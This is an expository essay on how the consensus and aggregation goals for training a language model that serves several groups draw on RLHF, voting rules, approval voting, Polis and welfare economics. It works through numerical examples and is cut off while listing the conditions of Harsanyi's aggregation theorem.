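# Consensus and aggregation as goals for aligning a language model with several groups: their roots in voting, polling and social choice

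## What problem are the consensus and aggregation goals meant to solve?

Developers of chatbots usually finish training a language model by asking people to judge its responses and then adjusting the model towards the responses they prefer. These judges do not all want the same thing, and neither do the model's eventual users. Where their wishes conflict, the trainers need a rule for what counts as a good compromise. Consensus and aggregation are two such rules, and *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) presents both as goals for a model that must serve several groups. Under the consensus goal, trainers seek the model that comes closest to meeting every group's requirements at once. Under the aggregation goal, they combine the groups' utilities (numbers for how well the model serves each group) into a single figure and optimise that.

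In one example from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses with human verdicts, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal, while the other lists some acceptable ways. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this pair as an example of disagreement among annotators, the people who judge the responses.

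Suppose the disagreement ran along group lines, where a group is a set of people whom the trainers treat as sharing one view of what a good response is. One group wants the refusal and the other wants the list. Giving each group its own model would solve the problem, but here both groups must share one. A language model is a policy, a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The trainers can make the policy always refuse, always answer, or do each half the time. They can also train it to give a third response that neither group would have written, such as a warning followed by milder methods. Each of these options gives at least one group less than it wanted.

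### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes its standard form, which begins with an annotator comparing two responses to a prompt $x$ and picking the better one. Trainers rely on comparisons because people can recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can specify it in advance.

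The next step turns the comparisons into a reward, a number $r(x,y)$ that scores response $y$ to prompt $x$. For this the trainers need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the customary one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts an even split. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that it wins about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward for a prompt doesn't change them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from an equivalent form in which each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$; writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ gives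 the formula above. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common objective for training reward models is still based on Bradley–Terry.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimises, over all comparisons with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$,

$$\sum \log\big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\big).$$

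A term in this sum is close to zero when the model scores the preferred response much higher than the other, and it grows when the model scores the other response higher. The reward model is useful because, once trained, it can score responses that no human has compared.

Finally the trainers adjust the policy $\pi$ to earn a high expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$:

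$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one. Without it, training could shift the policy towards strange texts that score highly but are unlike any in the reward model's comparison data, where its scores are unreliable. A larger $\beta$ gives reward more weight relative to the KL term. In the ideal case, the solution multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

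If 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry model puts A's reward ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. If the starting model gave each response a probability of one half, a policy with $\beta = 1$ will produce A 60% of the time, and one with $\beta = 10$ will produce it about 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimization in the last step can magnify a seemingly minor error in the reward in this way.

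Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, for instance, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. But it makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so the problem described below also applies to it.

### Why one reward treats disagreement as noise

If annotators prefer response A to response B in 60% of comparisons, the responses may be close in quality, with each annotator choosing A six times in ten. Or 60% of annotators might always choose A while the other 40% always choose B. The pooled comparisons look the same in both cases, so trainers fit the same reward to both.

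The theory behind the method accounts only for the wavering. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe RLHF as assuming a ground-truth reward that people's preferences reflect "up to noise". On this assumption, an annotator who picks B has made a chance error about a question with one right answer. Annotators would then be interchangeable, and collecting more of their verdicts would average the errors away. That is reasonable for a question of arithmetic but wrong for the pet prompt, where more data would only measure the split more precisely.

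*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't given to the reward model. Its main example is the annotator's identity. The paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it deprives poorer students of information they depend on.

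Put numbers on it. If 80% of users are high-income and all of them prefer the other content, while the remaining 20% all want the grant information, the fitted reward puts the other content ahead by $\ln 4$, about 1.39. It would do so whether the grant information was worth a great deal to the poorer students or almost nothing. The gap records a headcount. (With many candidate responses the fitted reward ranks them as an old voting rule, the Borda count, would.)

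Zhang and colleagues have the most direct evidence of how often annotators genuinely disagree. They obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets, MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, where three to five did. After excluding pairs on which everyone was neutral or nearly so, they found annotators on opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then examined samples of these disagreements to find the causes. Errors in the responses, such as invented facts, contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, while verbosity contributed to 38% and 44%, respectively.

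This is good evidence against the noise assumption but weaker evidence that groups exist, because most of the disagreement Zhang and colleagues found is individual taste. Liking short answers doesn't make someone part of a community with a settled view. Disputes over safety, such as the one the pet prompt represents, made up 16% of the disagreements in one dataset and none in the other.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how reward models treat such pairs. In principle, a Bradley–Terry model trained on every verdict should give one response only a narrow lead when people split 60–40. Trainers often replace the verdicts on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which removes the information about how divided people were. But even when they trained models on all the individual verdicts and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset, the leads on divided pairs were similar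 to those on pairs where people agreed. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe the usual outcome as a majoritarian compromise, which seems an accurate description.

A cleverer fit to the pooled data apparently cannot find the groups from pairwise comparisons alone. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) relays a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses. Knowing who gave each verdict would help, but the record is often missing. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found few datasets that allowed it to compare different pools of annotators on the same items. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations, only one participant rates each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. HelpSteer2's public files held combined scores without identities, and Zhang and colleagues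 needed its creators' help to obtain the individual ratings. In practice, a trainer who wants a fair compromise between groups has to decide from outside the data who the groups are.

### Some vocabulary from social choice theory

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's views into one collective decision. The options are called alternatives, and a profile lists each person's preferences over them. A voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner, or several tied winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses the more general name "social choice rule".

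The rule matters as much as the profile. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an alternative two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff removes the alternative with the fewest first places, which is C, and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. Pairwise majorities form a cycle, since A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10 and C beats A by 15 to 8. A rule called ranked pairs resolves the cycle by disregarding the narrowest majority, A's one-vote win over B, and elects B. Three reasonable rules therefore elect three different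 winners from the same ballots, and the ballots give no basis for choosing among the rules.

All three rules use ordinal information, which is the order in which each person ranks the alternatives. Cardinal information also includes the size of the differences, for example that one student would lose far more from missing the grant information than another would gain from skipping it. A social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's utilities into one measure of how well the whole population does, needs cardinal information. (Kenneth Arrow, whose work around 1950 founded the modern field, used the same term for a rule that turns everyone's rankings into one collective ranking.) Even cardinal information does not establish whether one person's unit of satisfaction equals another's. Arrow held that such comparisons have no meaning, and the economist Amartya Sen replied that a planner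 who wants to rank outcomes by social welfare may need them.

Comparisons of responses are ordinal, meaning that an annotator says which response is better but not by how much. The learned reward looks cardinal, but its numbers come from the Bradley–Terry assumption about how often people choose one response over another, as the grant example showed. Any welfare formula that uses these rewards also relies on that assumption.

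The alternatives are also less obvious than in an election. Conitzer and colleagues consider several options: every possible setting of the network's parameters (impractical to vote on), a handful of sampled responses, all possible responses, or probability distributions over responses. RLHF annotators compare responses, but the consensus and aggregation goals are criteria for choosing between policies, which are distributions over responses. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a rule may choose among objects of one type while people vote on another. Opinions about responses then have to be converted into evaluations of policies, which the standard pipeline does by averaging the reward of the responses each policy produces.

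### The two goals and where they came from

Xiong and Singh change the pipeline before they bring in any groups. They argue that people find it easier to compare two things on one quality at a time than to say which is better overall. A reviewer, for example, can compare two papers on novelty, then clarity, then correctness. Each quality is an objective with its own reward, so a policy has one expected reward per objective. The groups differ in how much weight they put on each. *Scaling Up AI Alignment* (Singh, 2026) describes the purpose as accounting for the preferences of multiple stakeholder groups.

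This arrangement moves some of the disagreement from the comparisons to the weights, where trainers can see it. Two annotators who would never agree on which answer to the pet prompt is better might agree on which is more informative. They probably would not agree on which is less harmful, since one of them may think that a refusal does harm by leaving the owner to improvise. Separating the objectives works only to the extent that people interpret each one the same way.

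In a simplified example, one group demands a reward of at least 1 on harmlessness, another demands a reward of at least 1 on humour, and no available policy has rewards that sum to more than 1.5. Meeting both demands would require a total of at least 2, so no policy can do it, and the trainer must still decide which policy to choose. Under the consensus goal, the trainer looks for the policy that comes nearest to satisfying both groups at once. Under the aggregation goal, the trainer must first choose an aggregation formula, which may favour the average across groups or protect whichever group does worse.

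Language models had already been trained to seek consensus. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes experiments in which small groups of people wrote down their opinions on a question, and a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla learned to draft statements that the group would be likely to endorse. Each statement was written for people whose views the model had just read, so its scope was narrower than that of a policy for everyone. A family of social welfare functions guided the training, so even this search for consensus used aggregation.

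Xiong and Singh trace their aggregation goal to social choice theory, which has a large literature, and their consensus goal to "poll theory". They cite no source for "poll theory", and no established field has that name. The academic study of polls is called survey methodology. It is a branch of applied statistics that covers whom to ask, how to word the questions and what the answers imply about a population, but not how to find a compromise between respondents. In their later plain-language account, Shapira and colleagues do not use the phrase and place the whole project "in the spirit of social choice". Readers therefore have to reconstruct the ideas behind the consensus goal from work on voting and on polls.

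## Which ideas about voting and polls lie behind the consensus goal?

Under the consensus goal, each group has a target set: all the reward vectors it would accept as good enough, where a reward vector lists a policy's expected rewards, one for each objective. The trainer looks for the policy whose reward vector comes closest to the region where all the target sets overlap. Xiong and Singh write this as

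$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi \; d\Big(S(\pi),\; \bigcap_{n=1}^{N} W^{(n)}\Big).$$

Here $W^{(n)}$ is the target set of group $n$, $S(\pi)$ is the policy's reward vector minus the KL penalty, and $d$ is straight-line distance. In the example with harmlessness and humour, the target sets overlap wherever both rewards are at least 1. The two rewards can sum to at most 1.5, so the policy closest to the overlap scores 0.75 on each, and each group falls short by 0.25.

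The formula combines the idea that everyone should find the outcome acceptable with the idea that, when no such outcome is available, the trainer should settle for the nearest one. Xiong and Singh took their use of distance from work on Blackwell approachability, the part of game theory that deals with steering average payoffs towards a chosen set. The rest of the goal's background is a reconstruction based on unanimity rules, approval voting, distance-based accounts of voting rules and the online opinion platform Polis, all of which contain versions of the same ideas. There is no evidence that Xiong and Singh had any of these in mind.

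### Unanimity and the power to block

Requiring everyone's vote is the simplest way to make sure that everyone accepts a decision. Unanimity is the extreme case of a quota rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines as electing any candidate whose share of the vote reaches a fixed quota. Supermajority rules set the quota between one half and the whole electorate, as the US Senate does when it requires 60 of its 100 members to end a debate. Raising the quota makes it more likely that no candidate will reach it.

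The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a well-known defence of unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. This person expects external costs from other people's actions, including those of a majority that outvotes them, and decision-making costs from taking part in the process. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock use the example of an oil field with many owners. If a majority sets the drilling quotas, an owner with more modern equipment may have to obey limits that suit the others. Only a rule that requires this owner's consent reduces the expected external costs to zero.

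Unanimity also fits a cautious standard in welfare economics, the Pareto test, which counts a change as an improvement only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Economists who refuse to weigh one person's gain against another's loss can endorse only changes that pass this test, and they treat unanimous agreement as evidence that a change passes. The consensus goal has a similar attraction, because a policy inside every target set satisfies each group by its own standard, and the trainer doesn't have to decide whose satisfaction matters more. If no such policy exists, the trainer has to weigh one group's shortfall against another's, such as a shortfall in harmlessness against one in humour.

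Buchanan and Tullock did not recommend unanimity for everything. Bargaining becomes much harder as more people have to agree, so a sensible person might accept majority rule on many matters, and everyone might consent to a constitution that allows it. Their case for unanimity also relies on compensation. If a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, a tax on them could pay for equipment to clean the smoke, and both sides could vote for the plan. Groups that share a language model can't pay each other this way. The closest they come is a trade between objectives, in which a group accepts less of a quality it cares little about.

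The standard objection is that a right to block change favours whoever likes things as they are. The political scientist Rae (1975) went further and called consensual decision "logically unattainable". When people disagree, leaving things alone is also a decision, and it binds those who wanted change. If a factory owner can veto smoke controls, the neighbours go on breathing smoke they never agreed to.

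Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, as stated in Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), is that with two alternatives, simple majority is the only rule that treats all voters equally, treats both alternatives equally and lets a single changed vote break a tie. A supermajority rule can treat the alternatives equally only by declaring a tie whenever neither reaches the quota. If the status quo stands in those cases, the rule is biased toward it.

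High quotas can even hurt minorities. McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority best because it gives losers the greatest chance of overturning a bad outcome. Suppose eight voters form two blocs of three and one bloc of two. If a measure needs five votes, any two blocs can pass it together, so the smallest bloc is as useful an ally as the others. If it needs six, the only two blocs that can pass it together are the larger ones, so the smallest loses its bargaining power. If it needs seven, no two blocs are enough, and the existing arrangement becomes very hard to change.

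The strongest form of this objection does not apply to the consensus goal, because no default takes over when groups disagree. Training always produces some policy, and no group can stop it from doing so. The KL penalty still creates a weaker bias toward the starting model, because it penalizes a policy for every move away from that model, whichever group wanted the move.

### Approval ballots and the distance to them

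In approval voting, voters indicate which candidates they could accept, rather than which one they prefer, as in most elections. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (Nathan, 2023) describes a form in which each voter approves as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. An approval ballot resembles a target set because both separate acceptable options from unacceptable ones without ranking the acceptable ones.

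Distance comes in when voters elect a committee. Write each ballot as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every candidate the voter approves, and write each possible committee the same way. The Hamming distance between a ballot and a committee is the number of places where the two rows differ. It counts the approved candidates who were left out as well as the unapproved ones who got in. If $b_i$ is the ballot of voter $i$ and $c$ is a committee of $k$ members, two ways of choosing the committee are

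$$\text{minisum: } \min_c \sum_i d(c, b_i), \qquad\qquad \text{minimax: } \min_c \max_i d(c, b_i).$$

Minisum is ordinary counting, since the $k$ candidates with the most approvals always have the smallest total distance. Minimax minimises the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied voter (Byrka and Sornat, 2014, *PTAS for Minimax Approval Voting*).

Sivarajan (2016), *A Generalization of the Minisum and Minimax Voting Methods*, shows how much the results of the two methods can differ. In its example, a thousand voters elect two of four candidates, $A_1$, $A_2$, $B_1$ and $B_2$. 998 voters approve $A_1$ and $A_2$, one approves $A_1$ and $B_2$, and one approves $B_1$ and $B_2$. The table gives the distances for the four relevant committees.

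| Committee | From each of the 998 | From the $A_1, B_2$ voter | From the $B_1, B_2$ voter | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1, A_2$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| $A_1, B_2$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1,998 | 2 |
| $A_1, B_1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2,000 | 2 |
| $A_2, B_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2,000 | 2 |

Minisum elects $A_1$ and $A_2$, as almost every voter wished. Minimax rules out that committee because one voter is at distance 4 from it. Three other committees tie with a maximum distance of 2. Sivarajan names $A_1$ and $B_2$ as the winners, and a tie-break on total distance would also choose them. $A_2$ loses a seat because of one ballot, despite the approval of 998 voters. If the $B_1, B_2$ voter had voted with the 998, the committee of $A_1$ and $A_2$ would have tied for the smallest maximum distance and had by far the lowest total.

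Sivarajan's remedy is to raise each distance to a power $p$ before adding. Setting $p = 1$ gives minisum, and minimax is the limit as $p$ grows. (The power means of welfare economics use a similar parameter.) In another of his elections, 500 voters approve $A_1$ and $A_2$, 350 approve $B_1$ and $B_2$, and the other 150 approve one of each. Minisum elects $A_1$ and $A_2$, leaving 350 people with neither of their choices. Minimax produces a tie, because every possible committee is at distance 4 from at least one voter. With $p = 2$, the winners are $A_1$ and $B_1$, and only 20 people get neither choice.

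Like minimax, the consensus goal ignores how many people or groups share a position. Adding a second group with the same demands as an existing one leaves the overlap of the target sets unchanged, just as the largest distance is the same whether one person or 998 people cast a given ballot. If the 998 voters formed one group and the $B_1, B_2$ voter formed another, the formula would treat the two groups alike. Whether this is desirable depends on who is in the small group, because the formula would protect a handful of eccentrics as much as the low-income students who need the grant information.

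In another respect, the goal is milder than minimax. Straight-line distance depends on the sum of the squared shortfalls on each objective, which amounts to setting $p = 2$ in the harmlessness and humour example. The group further from its demand therefore has more influence on the result, but the other group's shortfall still counts.

Minimax also rewards exaggeration. Byrka and Sornat cite a proof that if a voting method never gives anyone a reason to misreport their approvals, its worst-case guarantee can be no better than $2 - \frac{2}{k+1}$ times the smallest possible largest distance, which is 4/3 for a committee of two. A method that always finds the exact minimax committee must therefore sometimes reward a dishonest ballot. The consensus goal creates the same incentive. If the humour group demanded 2 instead of the 1 it needs, the closest policy would move from 0.75 on each objective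 to 0.25 on harmlessness and 1.25 on humour, giving the group more than it needs.

### The nearest electorate that agrees

Voting theorists have a general recipe for getting as close to agreement as possible. As Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance Rationalization of Anonymous and Homogeneous Voting Rules*, explain it, the recipe starts with a consensus class, a set of elections whose result is obvious because the voters agree in some specified sense. It also needs a distance between elections. The winner of any other election is then whoever wins the nearest election in the consensus class. In symbols, if $\mathcal{K}_r$ is the set of agreed elections that candidate $r$ wins, the winner of election $E$ is

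$$\arg\min_r \; \min_{E' \in \mathcal{K}_r} d(E, E').$$

One idea behind the consensus goal is that voters' preferences can be viewed as "an imperfect approximation to some kind of consensus" (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2010, *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type*).

One common distance, the swap distance, counts the pairs of candidates that two rankings put in opposite orders and sums these counts over all voters. The Kemeny rule combines this distance with the strictest consensus class, in which all voters have identical rankings. The Dodgson rule, which Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed in 1876, uses a looser class that requires only a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote.

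Grossi works through an election with 60 voters and three candidates:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | a | b | c |
| 17 | b | c | a |
| 2 | b | a | c |
| 10 | c | a | b |
| 8 | c | b | a |

There is no Condorcet winner, since a beats b by 33 to 27, b beats c by 42 to 18, and c beats a by 35 to 25. The Kemeny rule chooses, from the six possible rankings, the one that takes the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates to reach from all the voters' rankings. For the ranking b, c, a, 33 voters disagree about a and b, 18 about b and c, and 25 about a and c, which makes 76 swaps. This is the lowest total of the six (the next lowest is 80, for a, b, c), so b wins.

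The Dodgson rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of adjacent candidates in voters' rankings to become a Condorcet winner. Candidate b already beats c but needs 31 votes to beat a, four more than it has. Since 23 voters rank a just above b, swapping the two in four of those rankings would be enough. Candidate a would need six swaps and c would need 13, so b wins again.

Two more familiar rules fit the same recipe. Both take as their consensus class the elections in which everyone has the same first choice.

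| Rule | What counts as agreement | How distance is measured | Winner of the 60-voter election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Same first choice | Ballots changed | a, after 37 changes |
| Borda | Same first choice | Swaps | b, after 51 swaps |
| Kemeny | Same full ranking | Swaps | b, after 76 swaps |
| Dodgson | A Condorcet winner exists | Swaps | b, after 4 swaps |

Plurality and Borda share the same idea of agreement but can elect different candidates because they measure distance differently. "Nearest to consensus" therefore means little until someone chooses a distance, and the consensus goal uses straight-line distance. Small differences in the distance can matter. Young's rule elects the candidate who becomes a Condorcet winner after the fewest voters are removed, and it was earlier claimed to follow from counting changed ballots. Elkind and colleagues corrected this claim, showing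 that counting changed ballots produces a different rule that nobody had studied before. They also remark on how many voting rules can be defined by choosing a form of consensus and a distance. Since so many rules fit this description, it gives little reason to prefer any one of them.

The Kemeny rule has a second justification, which is in tension with the first. Suppose there is a true ranking, and each voter independently judges each pair of candidates correctly with the same probability, above one half. Grossi proves that the Kemeny ranking is then the one most likely to be true. The same calculation therefore applies whether disagreement is treated as error, as in standard RLHF, or as a real conflict that calls for compromise.

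The consensus goal differs from all these rules in what it changes. A voting theorist keeps the candidates fixed and looks for the smallest hypothetical change to the ballots that would make the voters agree (or, for Dodgson, give them a clear majority choice), whereas a trainer keeps the groups' demands fixed and looks for the policy nearest to what all groups accept. Enough swaps on the ballots will always produce agreement. The groups' target sets also always overlap, because under Xiong and Singh's definition every group accepts sufficiently high rewards on all objectives, but there may be no policy that achieves those rewards. The same definition makes no provision for a group that wants less of something, so a group that dislikes humour can only give it no weight, whereas a voter can rank a candidate last.

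*Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty* (2023), which has environmental policy in view, is a closer match, because it keeps people's opinions fixed and moves the proposal. Each person $i$ has a position $x_i$, and the probability that they accept a proposal $x$ falls as its squared distance from $x_i$ grows. If people decide independently, the probability that all of them accept is a product:

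$$P(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i\big(d^2(x, x_i)\big),$$

where each $\phi_i$ is a decreasing function. If every $\phi_i(s)$ is $e^{-s}$, maximising this product is the same as minimising the sum of squared distances, and with ordinary straight-line distance the best proposal is the average of everyone's positions. With other functions the answer can change, but a product always has the property that one factor near zero drags down the whole. Someone who is almost certain to refuse can sink a proposal that everybody else likes.

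### Agreement across groups in Polis

Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements from other participants, relies on the same property. Of the four bodies of work, it comes closest to a theory of consensus drawn from polls. It first sorts participants into opinion groups by how similarly they vote. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes the procedure, which forms the groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and chooses the number of groups using a statistic called the silhouette coefficient.

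Polis then scores each statement by estimating, for every group, the chance that a random member would agree with it, and multiplying the estimates. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the purpose as countering the "tyranny of the majority". If $V_g$ members of group $g$ voted on the statement and $A_g$ of them agreed, the score is

$$\prod_{g} \frac{A_g + 1}{V_g + 2}.$$

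The extra 1 and 2 are pseudocounts, equivalent to one imaginary vote in favour and one against. They set the estimate at one half for a group that has not voted and prevent division by zero. They also limit the power of very small groups. A group of one opponent multiplies the score by 1/3, while a group of 100 opponents multiplies it by 1/102, which is almost a veto.

Suppose 2,000 participants fall into groups of 900, 900 and 200 (45%, 45% and 10%). They all vote on two statements, one supporting longer library hours and the other supporting closing a street to cars.

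| Statement | Support in the first group of 900 | Support in the second group of 900 | Support in the group of 200 | Support overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer library hours | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.42 |
| Closing the street | 95% | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.18 |

An ordinary poll would put the street closure ahead by 250 people. The Polis score puts the library hours ahead, at about 0.42 ($\frac{676}{902} \times \frac{676}{902} \times \frac{151}{202}$) against about 0.18 for the street closure ($\frac{856}{902} \times \frac{856}{902} \times \frac{41}{202}$). The group of 200 influences the result as much as a group of 900 does, and the consensus goal treats small groups the same way. This agreement is only among groups, because a quarter of the people in each one oppose the longer library hours.

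Polis also differs from the consensus goal in how it treats duplicate groups. If a group splits into two like-minded halves, the overlap of target sets stays the same, but the Polis score includes that group's level of support twice. The score could equally be an example of aggregation, since it multiplies the groups' levels of support into a single number.

The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of opinion groups, and that there is no one "right way" to find them. In the example, if a different clustering method merged the group of 200 with one of the groups of 900, support for the street closure would be 95% in one group and about 81% in the other, for a score of 0.77. The library hours would have 75% support in both groups, for a score of 0.56. The ranking would reverse even though no one had changed a vote. The consensus goal has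 the same weakness, because its formula takes the list of groups as given. If trainers fold a minority into a larger group, the minority no longer has its own target set, and the formula cannot reflect its members' dissatisfaction.

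## Which ideas about welfare lie behind the aggregation goal?

The aggregation goal requires a formula that turns several groups' utilities into a single number. Xiong and Singh take theirs from the power means, a family of formulas that economists derived from certain basic conditions of fairness and consistency. That work grew out of a proof that people's rankings alone do not contain enough information for a satisfactory collective ranking.

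### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow set five conditions for a procedure that combines everyone's rankings of some alternatives into one ranking for society. The procedure must accept every possible combination of individual rankings, and it must always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties but never a cycle. If everyone prefers one alternative to another, society must rank it higher. Society's ranking of any two alternatives may depend only on how people rank those two, which is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. There must also be no dictator, a person whose preferences prevail whatever anyone else wants. Arrow proved that when two or more people rank three or more alternatives, no procedure meets all five conditions.

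Majority voting on each pair of alternatives fails only the second condition, because majorities can form cycles. The Borda count never produces a cycle but violates independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with 15 voters and four alternatives, in which a first place earns four points and a last place one:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
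|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | x | z | w |
| 6 | x | z | w | y |
| 8 | z | x | y | w |

Here z beats x by 52 points to 51. Suppose the single voter in the top row switches to the ranking x, y, w, z. That voter still prefers x to z, and no other voter's ranking changes, but x now beats z by 52 to 51.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow called his conditions value judgments and accepted that a good procedure need not always satisfy every one. But dropping a condition has drawbacks. Majority voting works if the alternatives lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, as people might with tax rates. Responses that differ only in length might fit this pattern, but responses usually differ in many ways at once. Tolerating some inconsistency in the collective ranking helps little, because Allan Gibbard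 showed that a slightly weaker consistency requirement still leaves only procedures that give every member of some privileged set of people a veto. Most real voting rules, including the Borda count, give up independence.

The remaining way out of Arrow's theorem is to collect more than rankings, which Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call the most promising option. Arrow avoided a hard question by refusing to compare people's utilities. But rankings alone don't show who is badly off, so his approach also makes inequality impossible to discuss, as the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's 1998 award points out.

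### What each formula assumes about people

Sen replaced each person's ranking with a utility for every alternative and asked which features of those numbers carry real information. He found that measuring how strongly people feel is not enough by itself to escape Arrow's theorem. Suppose each person's utilities have their own arbitrary zero and unit, so they cannot be compared with anyone else's. If someone gives x a utility of 9 and y a utility of 1, a change of zero and unit can turn these into 2 and 1 without altering their meaning. Under the independence condition, society cannot use the person's utilities for other alternatives when it ranks x and y. It can use only the fact that the person prefers x to y, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

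Some way of comparing people with each other breaks the deadlock, and different formulas need different comparisons. With two groups, for example, outcome (1, 9) gives the first group a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 9, while outcome (4, 4) gives each of them 4. The sum ranks (1, 9) higher, by 10 to 8. Max-min, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, ranks (4, 4) higher because its lowest utility is 4 rather than 1.

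If the first group's zero is arbitrary, adding 5 to its utilities in both outcomes changes nothing of substance. The outcomes become (6, 9) and (9, 4). The sum still favours the first outcome by 2, but max-min now favours it too, because its lower utility is 6, compared with 4 in the second. Max-min therefore makes sense only if the groups' levels of utility are comparable. If the second group's unit is arbitrary, dividing its original utilities by 3 gives (1, 3) and (4, 1.33), and the sum now favours the second outcome. Adding utilities therefore makes sense only if a gain of one unit means the same for both groups.

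The table sets out the main possibilities, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| What is comparable between people | A statement that has meaning | A rule this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "This group prefers x to y" | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Levels | "This group is worse off than that one" | Max-min |
| Units | "This group gains twice as much as that one loses" | Sum of utilities |
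| A zero point | "This group is below the line and that one is above it" | Head count of those below the line |
| Levels, units and a zero point | "This group has three times the utility of that one" | Sum of the utilities' square roots, or of similar powers |

The head count, a crude measure of poverty, is the number of people below the poverty line. A trainer who counted the groups whose demands a policy failed to meet would be using the same rule, with the edge of each group's target set as the line. This rule requires no common scale of satisfaction, but it ignores how far below the line anyone is.

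The last row matters most for the aggregation goal. Rules that add square roots are called prioritarian, because they give more weight to gains for people who have less. They are a compromise between the sum and max-min, and their rankings depend on where zero is set. For the outcomes (1, 9) and (4, 4), the square roots add up to 4 in both cases. If every utility rises by 10, the totals become about 7.68 and 7.48, so the unequal outcome wins. In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers studied rules for utilities with comparable levels and units but no meaningful zero. They proved that under some mild conditions, such as treating everyone alike and not always letting the best-off person have their way, only two kinds of rule are possible: the sum (apart from how it handles ties) and leximin, a refinement of max-min that breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person. A compromise between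 the two therefore needs a meaningful zero, and it is far from clear that comparisons of chatbot responses can provide one.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The best-known argument for the sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published his aggregation theorem in 1955. It concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three conditions:

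- Each person's ranking of lotteries, from worse to better for that person, satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of lotteries, from worse to better for everyone together, satisfies the same axioms.
- If a lottery is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.
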